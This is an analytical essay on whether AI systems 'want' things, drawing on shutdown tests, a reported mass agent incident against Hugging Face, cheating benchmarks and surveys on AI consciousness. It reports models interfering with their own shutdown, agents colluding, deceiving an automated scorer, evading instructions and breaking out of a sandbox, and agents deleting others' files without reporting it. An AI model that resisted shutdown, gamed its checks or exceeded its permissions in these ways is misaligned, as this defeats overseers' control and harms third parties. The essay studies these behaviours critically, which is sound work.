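She also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks people credit these systems with far too much but warns that one with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only role-playing. The TaskRabbit worker solved the captcha whether or not the model wanted anything, and if Mitchell is right, a model that can act could also do much greater harm without wants.

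### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models some simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models were told that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of them interfered with the shutdown and carried on. With some wordings of the instructions, a few models did this in most runs, while others rarely or never did. In the early tests, telling the models to allow the shutdown made interference much less common but didn't always prevent it.

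These tests are a useful check on Boudry's claim that such resistance comes from melodramatic stories, because a list of maths problems is not melodramatic.

People who explain the results by wants may mean that the models were trying to survive or that they were trying to finish the maths. The second explanation doesn't require any attachment to life, as the off-switch calculation showed.

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the models they tested stopped interfering.

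This is good evidence against a drive to survive in those models, since such a drive should have persisted when the wording changed. It is much weaker evidence against goal pursuit. A model that gets round a shutdown to finish its maths, but accepts the shutdown once it learns that the user prefers this, is behaving like a contractor who works through bad weather but stops when the client cancels. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is reassuring because it suggests that people can redirect the model, even if the model has a goal.

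Palisade later tried clearer instructions on more models. Some still interfered, and the rate depended heavily on the wording. Models were also more likely to interfere when researchers told them they would never run again. A goal of finishing the maths problems does not easily explain this, because the problems go unfinished whether or not the model runs again. A drive to survive would explain it, and so would role play, since fictional characters who face permanent deletion usually resist.

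Putting the same fact in a dull memo, or promising that another copy will finish the problems, would help to separate these explanations.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) warns against reading too much into episodes like these. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. Trainers reported that their apes could form sentences, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs followed prompts from Nim's teachers. The paper describes similar faults in the newer research, including a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions and a habit of attributing behaviour to intentions that had not been established.

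The TaskRabbit story fits this criticism almost perfectly, including the prompting, which appears only in the transcripts. The shutdown tests fit it less well, because Palisade ran them many times and varied the instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda could find a simpler explanation because other people could repeat and change the test.

Gefter also draws on a version of the argument that real goals need a life at stake. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told her that an AI would care about surviving only if it had something like a real body, with parts that depended on one another and could fail. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether the chatbot holds together. He suggests that a robot that did care might ask to finish a job tomorrow if it started to overheat. Gefter infers that self-preservation has to be a system's core goal and can't be a subgoal.

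Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but some of Palisade's models kept themselves running even though they had no bodies to maintain. A system can therefore protect its own operation without caring about it in his sense. Gefter sees no reason to fear that AIs will trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown unless "we tell them to". Palisade's models did nothing that extreme, but the tests suggest that an instruction to finish some maths can be enough to make a model interfere with its shutdown mechanism.

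### What happened at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a collection of hacking exercises for AI agents. In each exercise, the agent must use a named flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these exercises. The agents were told to use only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

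OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but over the next few days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its internal systems and copied private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

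The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how a nonexistent check worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the correct flag for any exercise, and submitting it would have earned them a pass. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would also check their records for how they got the flag, and would fail them for cheating. ("Believed" here refers to the reasoning that the agents wrote down and acted on.) They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, but OpenAI wasn't using one of that kind.

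### The case for wants

This mistake is some of the best evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal. If their goal had been to get the flag, they should have stopped once they had it. Most of what they did makes sense if their goal was to pass and they believed what they wrote about the scorer. Similarly, many of the wrong turns taken by the model in the maze study would have been right on its own faulty map.

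The agents also gave up on methods that weren't helping. One agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, sent some of them to check whether Hugging Face's computers were connected to the programs in the exercises. When they found no connection, it seemed to abandon the attack. An agent that was only acting out a break-in would have had no reason to stop there.

Gowers had read little about the incident when he began his essay on extinction risk, and he later found some aspects of it disturbing. Cheung reports that Gowers now thinks this incident and similar ones show "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI can have the sort of wants that had worried people.

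If wants are functional, his verdict is well supported. But the agents' main goal, to pass a test, came from the prompt. That goal explains most of what they did, so there is no need to suppose one that would have lasted into a different task. At Hugging Face they mainly looked for clues about the scorer, though some looked for solutions to particular exercises, or for credentials and infrastructure the group could share. When the company locked the remaining agents out, one of them wrote that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Their behaviour does resemble the older worries in that they treated their instructions as an obstacle to the goal, and access to another company's computers became an instrumental subgoal.

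Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 471* that the scariest part was "communication and selflessness among machines". Some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercise so that the others could learn from the result. This would be hard to explain if each agent had wanted only to pass. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and that many joined the attack even though they recognised it as out of bounds and unethical.

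The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose, however. Recruiting agents looked for agents that had little budget left, and one recruiter reminded an agent that it had already spoiled its chances and would lose no score by volunteering. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so an agent may have volunteered because it treated another agent's message much like a user's instruction, rather than out of generosity.

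### Doctorow, LeCun and Kaplan on the incident

In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) tries to explain the incident without saying that the AI wanted anything. In the usual agent loop, he says, a simple program repeatedly prompts the chatbot for the next step, and the chatbot isn't really directing anything. Its suggestions come from its training data, which includes years of records from hacking competitions between human teams. He adds that hackers like to boast and describe their exploits as if they were in a film, so a model trained on their chat will write the same way.

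His explanation of the tone is convincing. Agents that found the message board wrote excited-sounding things like "OH MY GOD!". A model that had learned from excited hackers would write this way whether or not it felt anything, so these words are very poor evidence of felt desire.

Doctorow's explanation of the tactics is less successful. He argues that the agents weren't setting their own goals when they used a message board, because American schoolchildren have known the trick for about two decades. He recalls teenage girls who got round their school's ban on chat tools by talking in the comments under an old blog post. But those girls had a goal, which was to chat with their friends. People rarely invent their own tactics, and an old, borrowed one can still serve a purpose.

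Rao also expects a program of this kind to eventually make a bad guess and steer itself into a dead end. Many of the agents may have ended that way, but as a group they kept up a coordinated effort for several days, divided the work and recovered from many failures. That also counts against his prediction that training on a jumble of text wouldn't support long, coherent effort.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. LeCun said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and horribly designed. He called the incidents totally preventable.

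The first part is only half true, because OpenAI had asked the agents to complete the exercises but had also told them to use only the named flaw. The agents worked hard to complete the exercises and evaded the restriction. LeCun could reply that a system under pressure to succeed will naturally do this, but people who worry about goal pursuit have been saying something close to that.

His point about the sandboxes is stronger, since better ones might well have prevented the attack. But a leaky sandbox explains how the agents could get out, not why they searched so persistently for a way. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both views can be right if secure sandboxes prevent most attacks for now but containing more determined or skilful agents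 later requires better ones.

In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan described the fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up as "complete and absolute nonsense". The events at Hugging Face don't contradict him, because the agents weren't rebelling. The investigators found that when the agents wrote about altering their records, they were always trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

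Kaplan compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but he doesn't think the same is true of agents. This distinction is sensible because it depends on what a system can do. An agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether it does so to pass a test or out of resentment.

### Where behaviour comes from and what it is for

Suppose a chess player opens by offering a pawn. One spectator says she learned the opening from a book, and another says she is trying to control the centre of the board. Both can be right, because the first explains where the move came from and the second explains what it is for.

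Doctorow and Gowers can both be right in the same way. The agents probably picked up their tactics and writing style from human hackers through the training data, and further training seems to have made them unusually persistent. Their actions were aimed at getting a pass from the scorer. A behaviour can therefore serve a goal even if the model learned it from people rather than inventing it.

The two accounts conflict if "patterns from training data" means that the agents were only replaying a script. A chess player who has memorised an opening without understanding its purpose will keep playing it after her opponent makes it pointless. Researchers could test for this by telling some agents, truthfully, that nobody will check how they obtained the flag. Agents that want a pass should then submit the flag and stop, while agents that are acting out a hacking competition should carry on hacking.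 Another group could receive only exercises they can solve with the named flaw. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat in July usually had impossible exercises, which suggests that they cheated because they were stuck. But this was not a planned comparison, and the impossible exercises may have differed from the others in other ways.

Outsiders can't run these tests on the main model involved. Wijk and colleagues had no access to it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers didn't either. Their agreement with the company also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, the half of the explanation Doctorow cares about. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users hadn't intended, escaped from a test or made up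 results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

The evidence for wants also has a weakness, because some of it comes from an AI's summaries. Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators spent about $400,000 on having GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read them and pick out the interesting parts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries made the agents look more coordinated than they were. This is a version of the problem that Summerfield and colleagues described, with an AI as the overgenerous observer. The broad outline doesn't depend on the summaries, because the investigators also had the agents' messages, but individual accounts of what an agent was thinking may be less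 reliable.

### How often different models cheat

Incidents show that a behaviour is possible without showing how common it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. A reader might conclude that cheating is normal for language models.

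Later measurements suggest that it varies widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on ordinary tasks that an agent could complete by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

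The table gives results for five of the models, taken from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and press reports, including InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
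| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models are machines, so saying "it's only a machine" can't explain the difference or help a company decide which one to trust with its files. There is also no need to suppose that one model feels more than the other. Gray Swan could measure the rates without taking any view about feeling.

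The two Google models also differ by a factor of almost eight, which suggests that a tendency to cheat isn't a fixed property of language models or even of one company's methods, so developers may be able to reduce it. But InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

A cheating rate doesn't measure goal pursuit, however. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have been determined to free up space, or it may just have failed to check who was using the file. Researchers could find out by marking the file as in use and seeing whether the agent looks for something else to delete. A model with a low cheating rate may still be pursuing goals. An agent that keeps trying permitted methods until one works, and reports honestly when none does, is pursuing a goal that includes the limits its user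 set.

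## When the denial is correct and when it misleads the public

"The AI doesn't want anything" can be true of the AI's feelings but false of its behaviour, and a listener often can't tell which the speaker means. A simple way to find out is to replace "want" with "act to bring about" and ask whether the sentence is still true and still comforting.

A satnav set for Leeds acts to get the driver there, finding another route whenever the driver takes a wrong turning. The commonsense remark "The satnav doesn't want to get me to Leeds" is therefore true only about feelings, and it gives a driver who is worried about ending up in Leeds no reason to feel reassured.

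Some denials pass the test. "A chess engine doesn't want to take over the world" becomes "a chess engine doesn't act so as to take over the world", which is true and just as reassuring. A company might also say that its agent doesn't want to keep running once a job is finished. In terms of behaviour, this means the agent does nothing to keep itself running. If the company has checked this in many different situations, its customers can reasonably be reassured.

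The substitution shows what a sentence has to mean to reassure anyone, but somebody still has to examine the system to find out whether the sentence is true. Many denials don't contain the word "want". For those, you can ask what behaviour the listener is supposed to stop expecting, and check for that behaviour instead.

### Seven common denials

| Denial | Is it correct for current agents? | The matching claim about behaviour | Comfort that remains |
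|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't hate us | Probably | It doesn't harm people for the sake of harming them: probably true | Little, because harm can be a side effect |
| It has no urge to survive | Correct about evolved drives, uncertain about felt urges | It does nothing to stay switched on: false in some tests | Some, if it reliably stops when told |
| "I want to be free" is only role play | Usually | It does nothing to get free: true of a chatbot that can only write, needs checking for an agent | Depends on what its output controls |
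| It does nothing until someone starts it | Yes | It does only what that person asked: false in some cases | Little, because people start agents all the time |
| It feels nothing | Uncertain | None follows | None on its own |
| The company is responsible, not the program | Yes | People decide what to build and run: true | Some, if it makes companies more careful |
| It has no goals | No | It doesn't adjust its actions to reach a result: false | None |

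People who fear AI often say that it doesn't hate us. In a line that Skeptic magazine reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it could use your atoms for something else. Telling him that AI has no malice therefore doesn't answer him, though it does answer someone who is afraid of malice. When the columnist Neil Steinberg thought about AI catastrophe, he first pictured a jealous doorbell camera calling in a nuclear strike on a rival camera across the street. He was joking, but a person who really feared something like that would be right to feel reassured on learning that these devices don't feel jealousy.

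When people worry that an AI will try to survive, "it stops when you tell it to" is a better reassurance than the usual "it has no urge to survive", and a company can check whether it's true. Some of the models that Palisade tested interfered with their own shutdown, which can be observed without knowing whether they felt an urge. The models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested stopped interfering once the instructions gave the shutdown priority.

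The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues published the best-known account of role play in chatbots in *Nature* in 2023. They suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, or more exactly as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. They compared this with twenty questions. An honest human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a language model may not have settled on one. If you ask it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

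A chatbot's statement that it wants to be free may tell you little about the model. You can check by going back to the same point in the conversation and asking again, or by asking the model to play a contented librarian. If the librarian sounds just as sincere about loving the work, neither statement is much evidence about the model. Steinberg's Chicago Sun-Times column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* treats a chatbot's answer as a confession for comic effect. Deciding to "go straight to the source", he asked Google's Gemini how it would kill everyone. Gemini listed the kinds of catastrophe that safety researchers discuss, starting with the paperclip maker. Its answer summarized what people have written and didn't reveal any intentions of its own.

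But Shanahan and his colleagues, like Melanie Mitchell, didn't think role play was harmless. They pointed out that someone who has lost money to a chatbot won't be consoled to hear that it was playing a part. The denial is therefore right about desire, but it is comforting only as long as the character's words have no effects outside the conversation.

The claim that an AI "does nothing until someone starts it" is true, and it is equally true of a missile. OpenAI's staff started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they didn't ask for the attack. The denial is less reassuring because people often start agents, and an agent can do things that the person who started it didn't have in mind.

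### Who is responsible

People who object to talk of what AI wants often mean that the company is responsible, and that is also correct. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that an AI system consists of people as well as software. They warned that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of the people who drive technological harm for autonomy in the machine. MIT Technology Review's August 2026 opinion piece *Debates over AI consciousness are a trap* warns that treating AI as conscious could help companies avoid responsibility for harmful products, according to the summary in the magazine's Japanese edition.

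If people came to believe that a chatbot had experiences, some might blame it for harm that its maker could have prevented. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Strong majorities of both groups agreed that an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions.

But who should answer for a harm is a separate question from how likely the harm is. A dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone, and the dog may still bite. Responsibility reduces the danger when it gives the owner a reason to buy a muzzle. That works best for harms that are foreseeable and small enough for the owner to pay for, and less well for a catastrophe that might leave no court to sue in. Companies' responsibility for their AI systems therefore justifies demanding more of them, but it gives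 us little reason to assume that the systems are safe.

### How certain anyone can be that AI feels nothing

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made one of the strongest denials that AIs feel anything. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (September 2026), he wrote that AIs are not conscious, do not feel or suffer, and are "internally hollow". He was criticising Anthropic, which in January 2026 published a constitution for Claude that describes how it intends the model to behave and is also used in training. In it, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and that questions about Claude's consciousness remain "deeply uncertain".

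Suleyman's evidence supports a weaker claim than the one he opens with. He argues that consciousness probably evolved to help living things stay alive, and that language models have no body to keep in balance. But he also writes that the science isn't settled and that consciousness *may* arise only in living systems. He cites Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), whose subtitle calls consciousness "more likely" a property of life than of computation. Someone who accepts all this should conclude that current AI is probably not conscious. A commentary in Fortune (2025) had already called Suleyman overconfident, on the grounds that nobody can explain what consciousness is or how to measure it.

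Better tests may not settle the matter either. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that scientists can measure more and more of what AI does, but that no measurement shows that AI has experiences unless someone interprets it that way. Although they are wary of the movement to protect AI, their argument counts equally against anyone who says that a test has found consciousness in a chatbot and anyone who says that science has ruled it out.

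Suleyman's fairer complaint is that calling the question uncertain creates a "false equivalence", as if the two answers were equally likely. "Uncertain" can describe a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that some AI system already had experiences at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. A company that says it is uncertain would tell people more by giving a rough number and the theories of consciousness that the number depends on.

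He is also right that Claude's remarks about its moral status are not evidence about what it feels, because Anthropic trained it on a document that discusses the subject. The same is true of a model's denials when its developer trained it to say that it has no feelings.

Suleyman accepts step 1 of the reassurance but rejects its conclusion. He writes that AIs have no underlying motivations and, in the next sentence, that people design them to "accomplish goals set by humans", which is functional goal pursuit. He calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity an immense challenge, and he describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as able to coordinate, deceive and escape.

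Suleyman particularly fears that a model trained to think it might be conscious would act as though people owed it freedom, and might be impossible to control. This claim is about behaviour, so it could be true of a model that feels nothing. He says the effect is easy to see but cites no experiment that measured it. Researchers could look for it by training two copies of a model, one on a text that calls its moral status uncertain and the other on a text that calls it a tool, and comparing how often each copy evades shutdown.

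His argument also doesn't depend on the flat denial. In The Japan Times (2025), he called the debate about whether AI can truly be conscious a distraction and said the illusion of consciousness is what matters in the near term. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who works on AI safety, and his student Eric Elmoznino gave similar advice in *Science*. According to *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, they think that believing AI is conscious could get in the way of making it safe, and they recommend building more tool-like systems, at least for now. People can follow that advice and still be unsure what a chatbot feels.

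Looking at who benefits doesn't help much in deciding whether AI systems have experiences. The Fortune commentary suggests that there is an agenda behind the denial, because companies whose products can't be conscious avoid awkward questions. The MIT Technology Review piece suggests that talk of consciousness protects companies. Both could be correct whether or not AI systems experience anything.

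### What people believe about chatbots

In an early and much-cited 2024 survey, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that most of their American participants attributed at least some phenomenal consciousness to language models. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that people more familiar with AI attributed more of it.

Later figures look very inconsistent. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 people rated how likely it was that AI could have subjective consciousness. Only 11 chose "completely unlikely", and the paper counts the other 91% as believing that AI could be conscious in some way. Yet Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that only about 17% of Americans think some current AIs are sentient, based on a nationally representative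 survey of 1,344 adults in November 2026.

The difference may come largely from the questions. In 2024, the median member of the public thought there was a 5% chance that a chatbot has experiences. Someone with that view might well avoid answering "completely unlikely" on a scale of likelihood, and so would count towards the 91%. If asked whether any current AI was sentient, the same person would probably say no or that they weren't sure, and wouldn't count towards the 17%. Their answers could therefore support a headline saying that nearly everyone believes in conscious AI, or one saying that hardly anyone does.

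People may also say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) makes this distinction and criticizes many surveys for treating what users report as what they believe. Some attributions are indirect. A user who says that a chatbot "cares" may mean only that its replies were kind.

People also don't always connect feeling with ability. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributions of experience from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. But Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task in the survey for which a majority of AI researchers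 thought this. This is one way the reassurance could mislead someone who has never heard the argument about goals. Someone who thinks that judging a case takes feeling, and is sure that machines have none, may underestimate what machines will be able to do.

### What people fear

Fear of AI was widespread by autumn 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI causing human extinction, including 17% who thought extinction almost certain. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research chart in which 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. He adds that Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats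 and that a think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

The wording matters here too, because "could threaten" is easier to agree with than "will probably cause". In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an earlier YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. The September polls also followed Coxon's resignation and the publicity around it, so part of the gap may be a real change of opinion.

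In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The survey doesn't show why. These voters may have told themselves that a machine doesn't really want to kill anyone, or they may equally have thought that the danger was far off, that politicians couldn't do anything about it, or that rent was more urgent.

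Sentience Institute found that Americans were significantly more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, while the share who thought that some current AI was sentient hardly moved from 18%. More people described AI as having feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the number had fallen back to its 2021 level. Worry therefore grew without a lasting rise in the belief that AI has feelings. However, the institute surveyed different people each year, so its figures can't show what made any one person more worried.

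In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. It doesn't follow that people who agreed would be reassured to hear that AI feels nothing, since they might think AI without feelings is dangerous enough.

### Experiments on wording

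Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording by giving different wording to different groups. Between January and May 2026, 815 American adults answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles about it, and then answered more questions. Most read about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited both of these sets of articles into two versions, one that described the systems in human terms and one that avoided doing so. For example, where the first version says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the second says "the mechanisms behind them".

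The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, and whether people might lose control of AI, for instance by becoming unable to turn it off. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike the usual significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that wording makes no meaningful difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including blame and loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other.

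The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven of the 13 measures, and loss of control was among the inconclusive ones. The groups were fairly small, people read for less than an hour, and years of human-like descriptions might affect people more than one sitting. Still, the study counts against the common assumption that a few words about mental states are enough to frighten people or to make them blame the program instead of its developer.

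The remaining 97 of the 815 people read articles that warned of severe dangers from AI. They came away with a worse opinion of its effect on society (Bayes factor over 147,000) and less faith in safety testing, so reading could change some minds within an hour. The articles' claims about danger seem to have mattered more than whether they described AI in human terms.

These readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, which might suggest that frightening people about AI makes them think of it as a person. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, slightly smaller than one they call weak in the next paragraph.

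The effect of the reassurance on people who hear it is unknown, because none of this research measured how dangerous people think AI is after reading that it wants nothing or that it feels nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, also concludes that researchers still need to establish what part such language plays in fears about AI.

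An inexpensive experiment could test whether telling people that an agent feels nothing changes how they expect it to behave. Everyone would read the same description of an agent that keeps looking for new ways to finish a task. One group would also read that the agent feels nothing, another that its owners can switch it off at any time, and a third would read nothing more. The researchers would then ask participants how likely the agent is to do harm and what it will do if someone blocks its usual method. If the first group expects the agent to give up sooner than the third group does, they have inferred its behaviour from a claim about feeling, which is the mistake in step 2. If they expect the same persistence but feel calmer, something other than that inference is reassuring them.

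### Where reassuring articles found their comfort

Surprisingly few of the writers who tried to calm their readers in autumn 2026 argued mainly that AI lacks feelings. Cashmore comes closest, but even he allows that an unfeeling system could come to preserve itself.

Human control was a more common basis. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, written in late November for readers who might be stockpiling ammunition, Gyges (2026) argues that people can simply unplug today's AI, because it needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans around the clock. Gyges describes rogue AI as AI that someone forgot to turn off or wasn't watching, and says the remedy is to make companies pay attention, as the law does with airlines, pharmacists and banks. Gyges adds that AI mostly does what people tell it, and that the agents that hacked the wrong things in July had instructions to hack something.

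Little of this changes under the substitution test, because it was about behaviour and control from the start. But an off switch protects people only if somebody notices the problem in time and is willing to press it, and the agents at OpenAI worked together for days. Gyges therefore asks for supervision in the essay. Its readers can take only as much comfort as the companies' monitoring justifies, and Gyges thinks the companies are the more serious danger.

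The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan also blamed people. In an interview for the French newspaper Libération (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf, 2026), he attributed the Hugging Face incident to bad engineering and said that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong. He dismissed as science fiction the idea that the agents were "self-aware" and looking for a way to destroy humans. His comparison is a good one, and it shows why self-awareness is irrelevant, since chemical engineers take great care to prevent explosions even though explosions aren't self-aware.

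In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* offered some reassurance by citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which said that today's systems weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. This reassurance is sound because researchers can test abilities, but they have to repeat the tests for every new model. The abilities to measure are those the article says AI would have to get much better at, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The article doesn't list having feelings among them.

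Franzen relies partly on what an AI would value, as he expects a very intelligent one to want humanity to continue. In behavioural terms, he predicts that such an AI would act to keep people alive. That would be very comforting if true, but he gives little evidence for it. He also argues that people could fight back with the help of other powerful AIs on their side. This would work only if those AIs really were on people's side, so people would still need a way to make at least some powerful AIs safe to rely on.

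Ball doesn't draw his comfort from any of these sources. His complaint about who sets the terms of the debate is a fair reason to question Coxon and Hubinger as witnesses, but it isn't evidence of what the systems do.

These few articles aren't a survey of the press, but they suggest that writers who have to argue for calm at length soon turn to a stronger argument than "it feels nothing". That claim may be more common on its own in conversation, where nobody asks for the next step in the argument.

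### Warnings about machines waking up

Some warnings make the reassurance almost inevitable. If a writer says that AI is waking up and may soon turn on us, the warning makes the danger depend on consciousness, so a reader who doubts that machines can wake up can reject all of it. Only about 17% of Americans think that any current AI is sentient, so the writer has asked most of the audience to accept something they don't believe before they consider the danger.

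Critics of AI fears often answer this version. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and Anthony Zador, begins with films in which a sentient computer turns on its crew and a defence network becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. The piece in MIT Technology Review criticizes rhetoric that makes agents sound "awake and aware, but angry at their creators". *There is a question more important than “Does AI have consciousness?”*, a post from the CUNY Graduate Center, concludes that the anxiety about AI waking up "isn't actually about the machines—it's about us". A February 2025 article in Tech Policy Press treats fear of AI agents and sympathy for suffering AI as two uses of the same trick, appealing to people's readiness to see machines as human.

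These critics are responding to claims that people do make. When Sentience Institute released its latest survey, its co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis said that humanity was beginning to coexist with "another apex species", and in the same statement called for protection against rogue superintelligence. A system can evade its operators without being a species or being conscious, so the absurdity a sceptic may find in the talk of a species is not a reason to dismiss the danger of rogue superintelligence, though some may treat it as one.

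In January 2026, letters to the Guardian called consciousness a red herring in the debate about AI safety. This is good advice if it means that people should look at what a system does instead of asking whether it is conscious, which is Russell's view. But readers who know the danger only as a story about machines waking up may conclude that the danger is a red herring too. To prevent that misreading, writers should leave consciousness out of their warnings from the start.

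One objection to warnings of any kind is that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The review of human-like language reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that counts against this. People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about current harms. The review adds that funding and regulators' attention might still shift, which the experiment couldn't measure.

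### Describing what a system did

A writer can usually report an AI's behaviour without suggesting that it feels anything. The table gives some examples.

| Short wording | Wording that reports behaviour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agents wanted to pass the test | When one way of passing failed, the agents tried others, including ones their instructions ruled out | More than twice as long |
| The model refused to die | The model interfered with the shutdown and carried on with its maths problems | Less dramatic |
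| The chatbot longs to be free | The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free after a user asked about its feelings | Someone has to check what the user typed |
| The AI went rogue | The company's agent broke into a system that nobody had told it to enter | The writer has to know whose agent it was |

Avoiding human terms can make a description longer. In one passage that Hou and colleagues print, describing recommendation systems takes 51 words with human terms and 67 without them. Some of the extra words are useful because they specify that *companies* use the systems to influence what people buy, while the shorter version attributed the influence to the systems alone.

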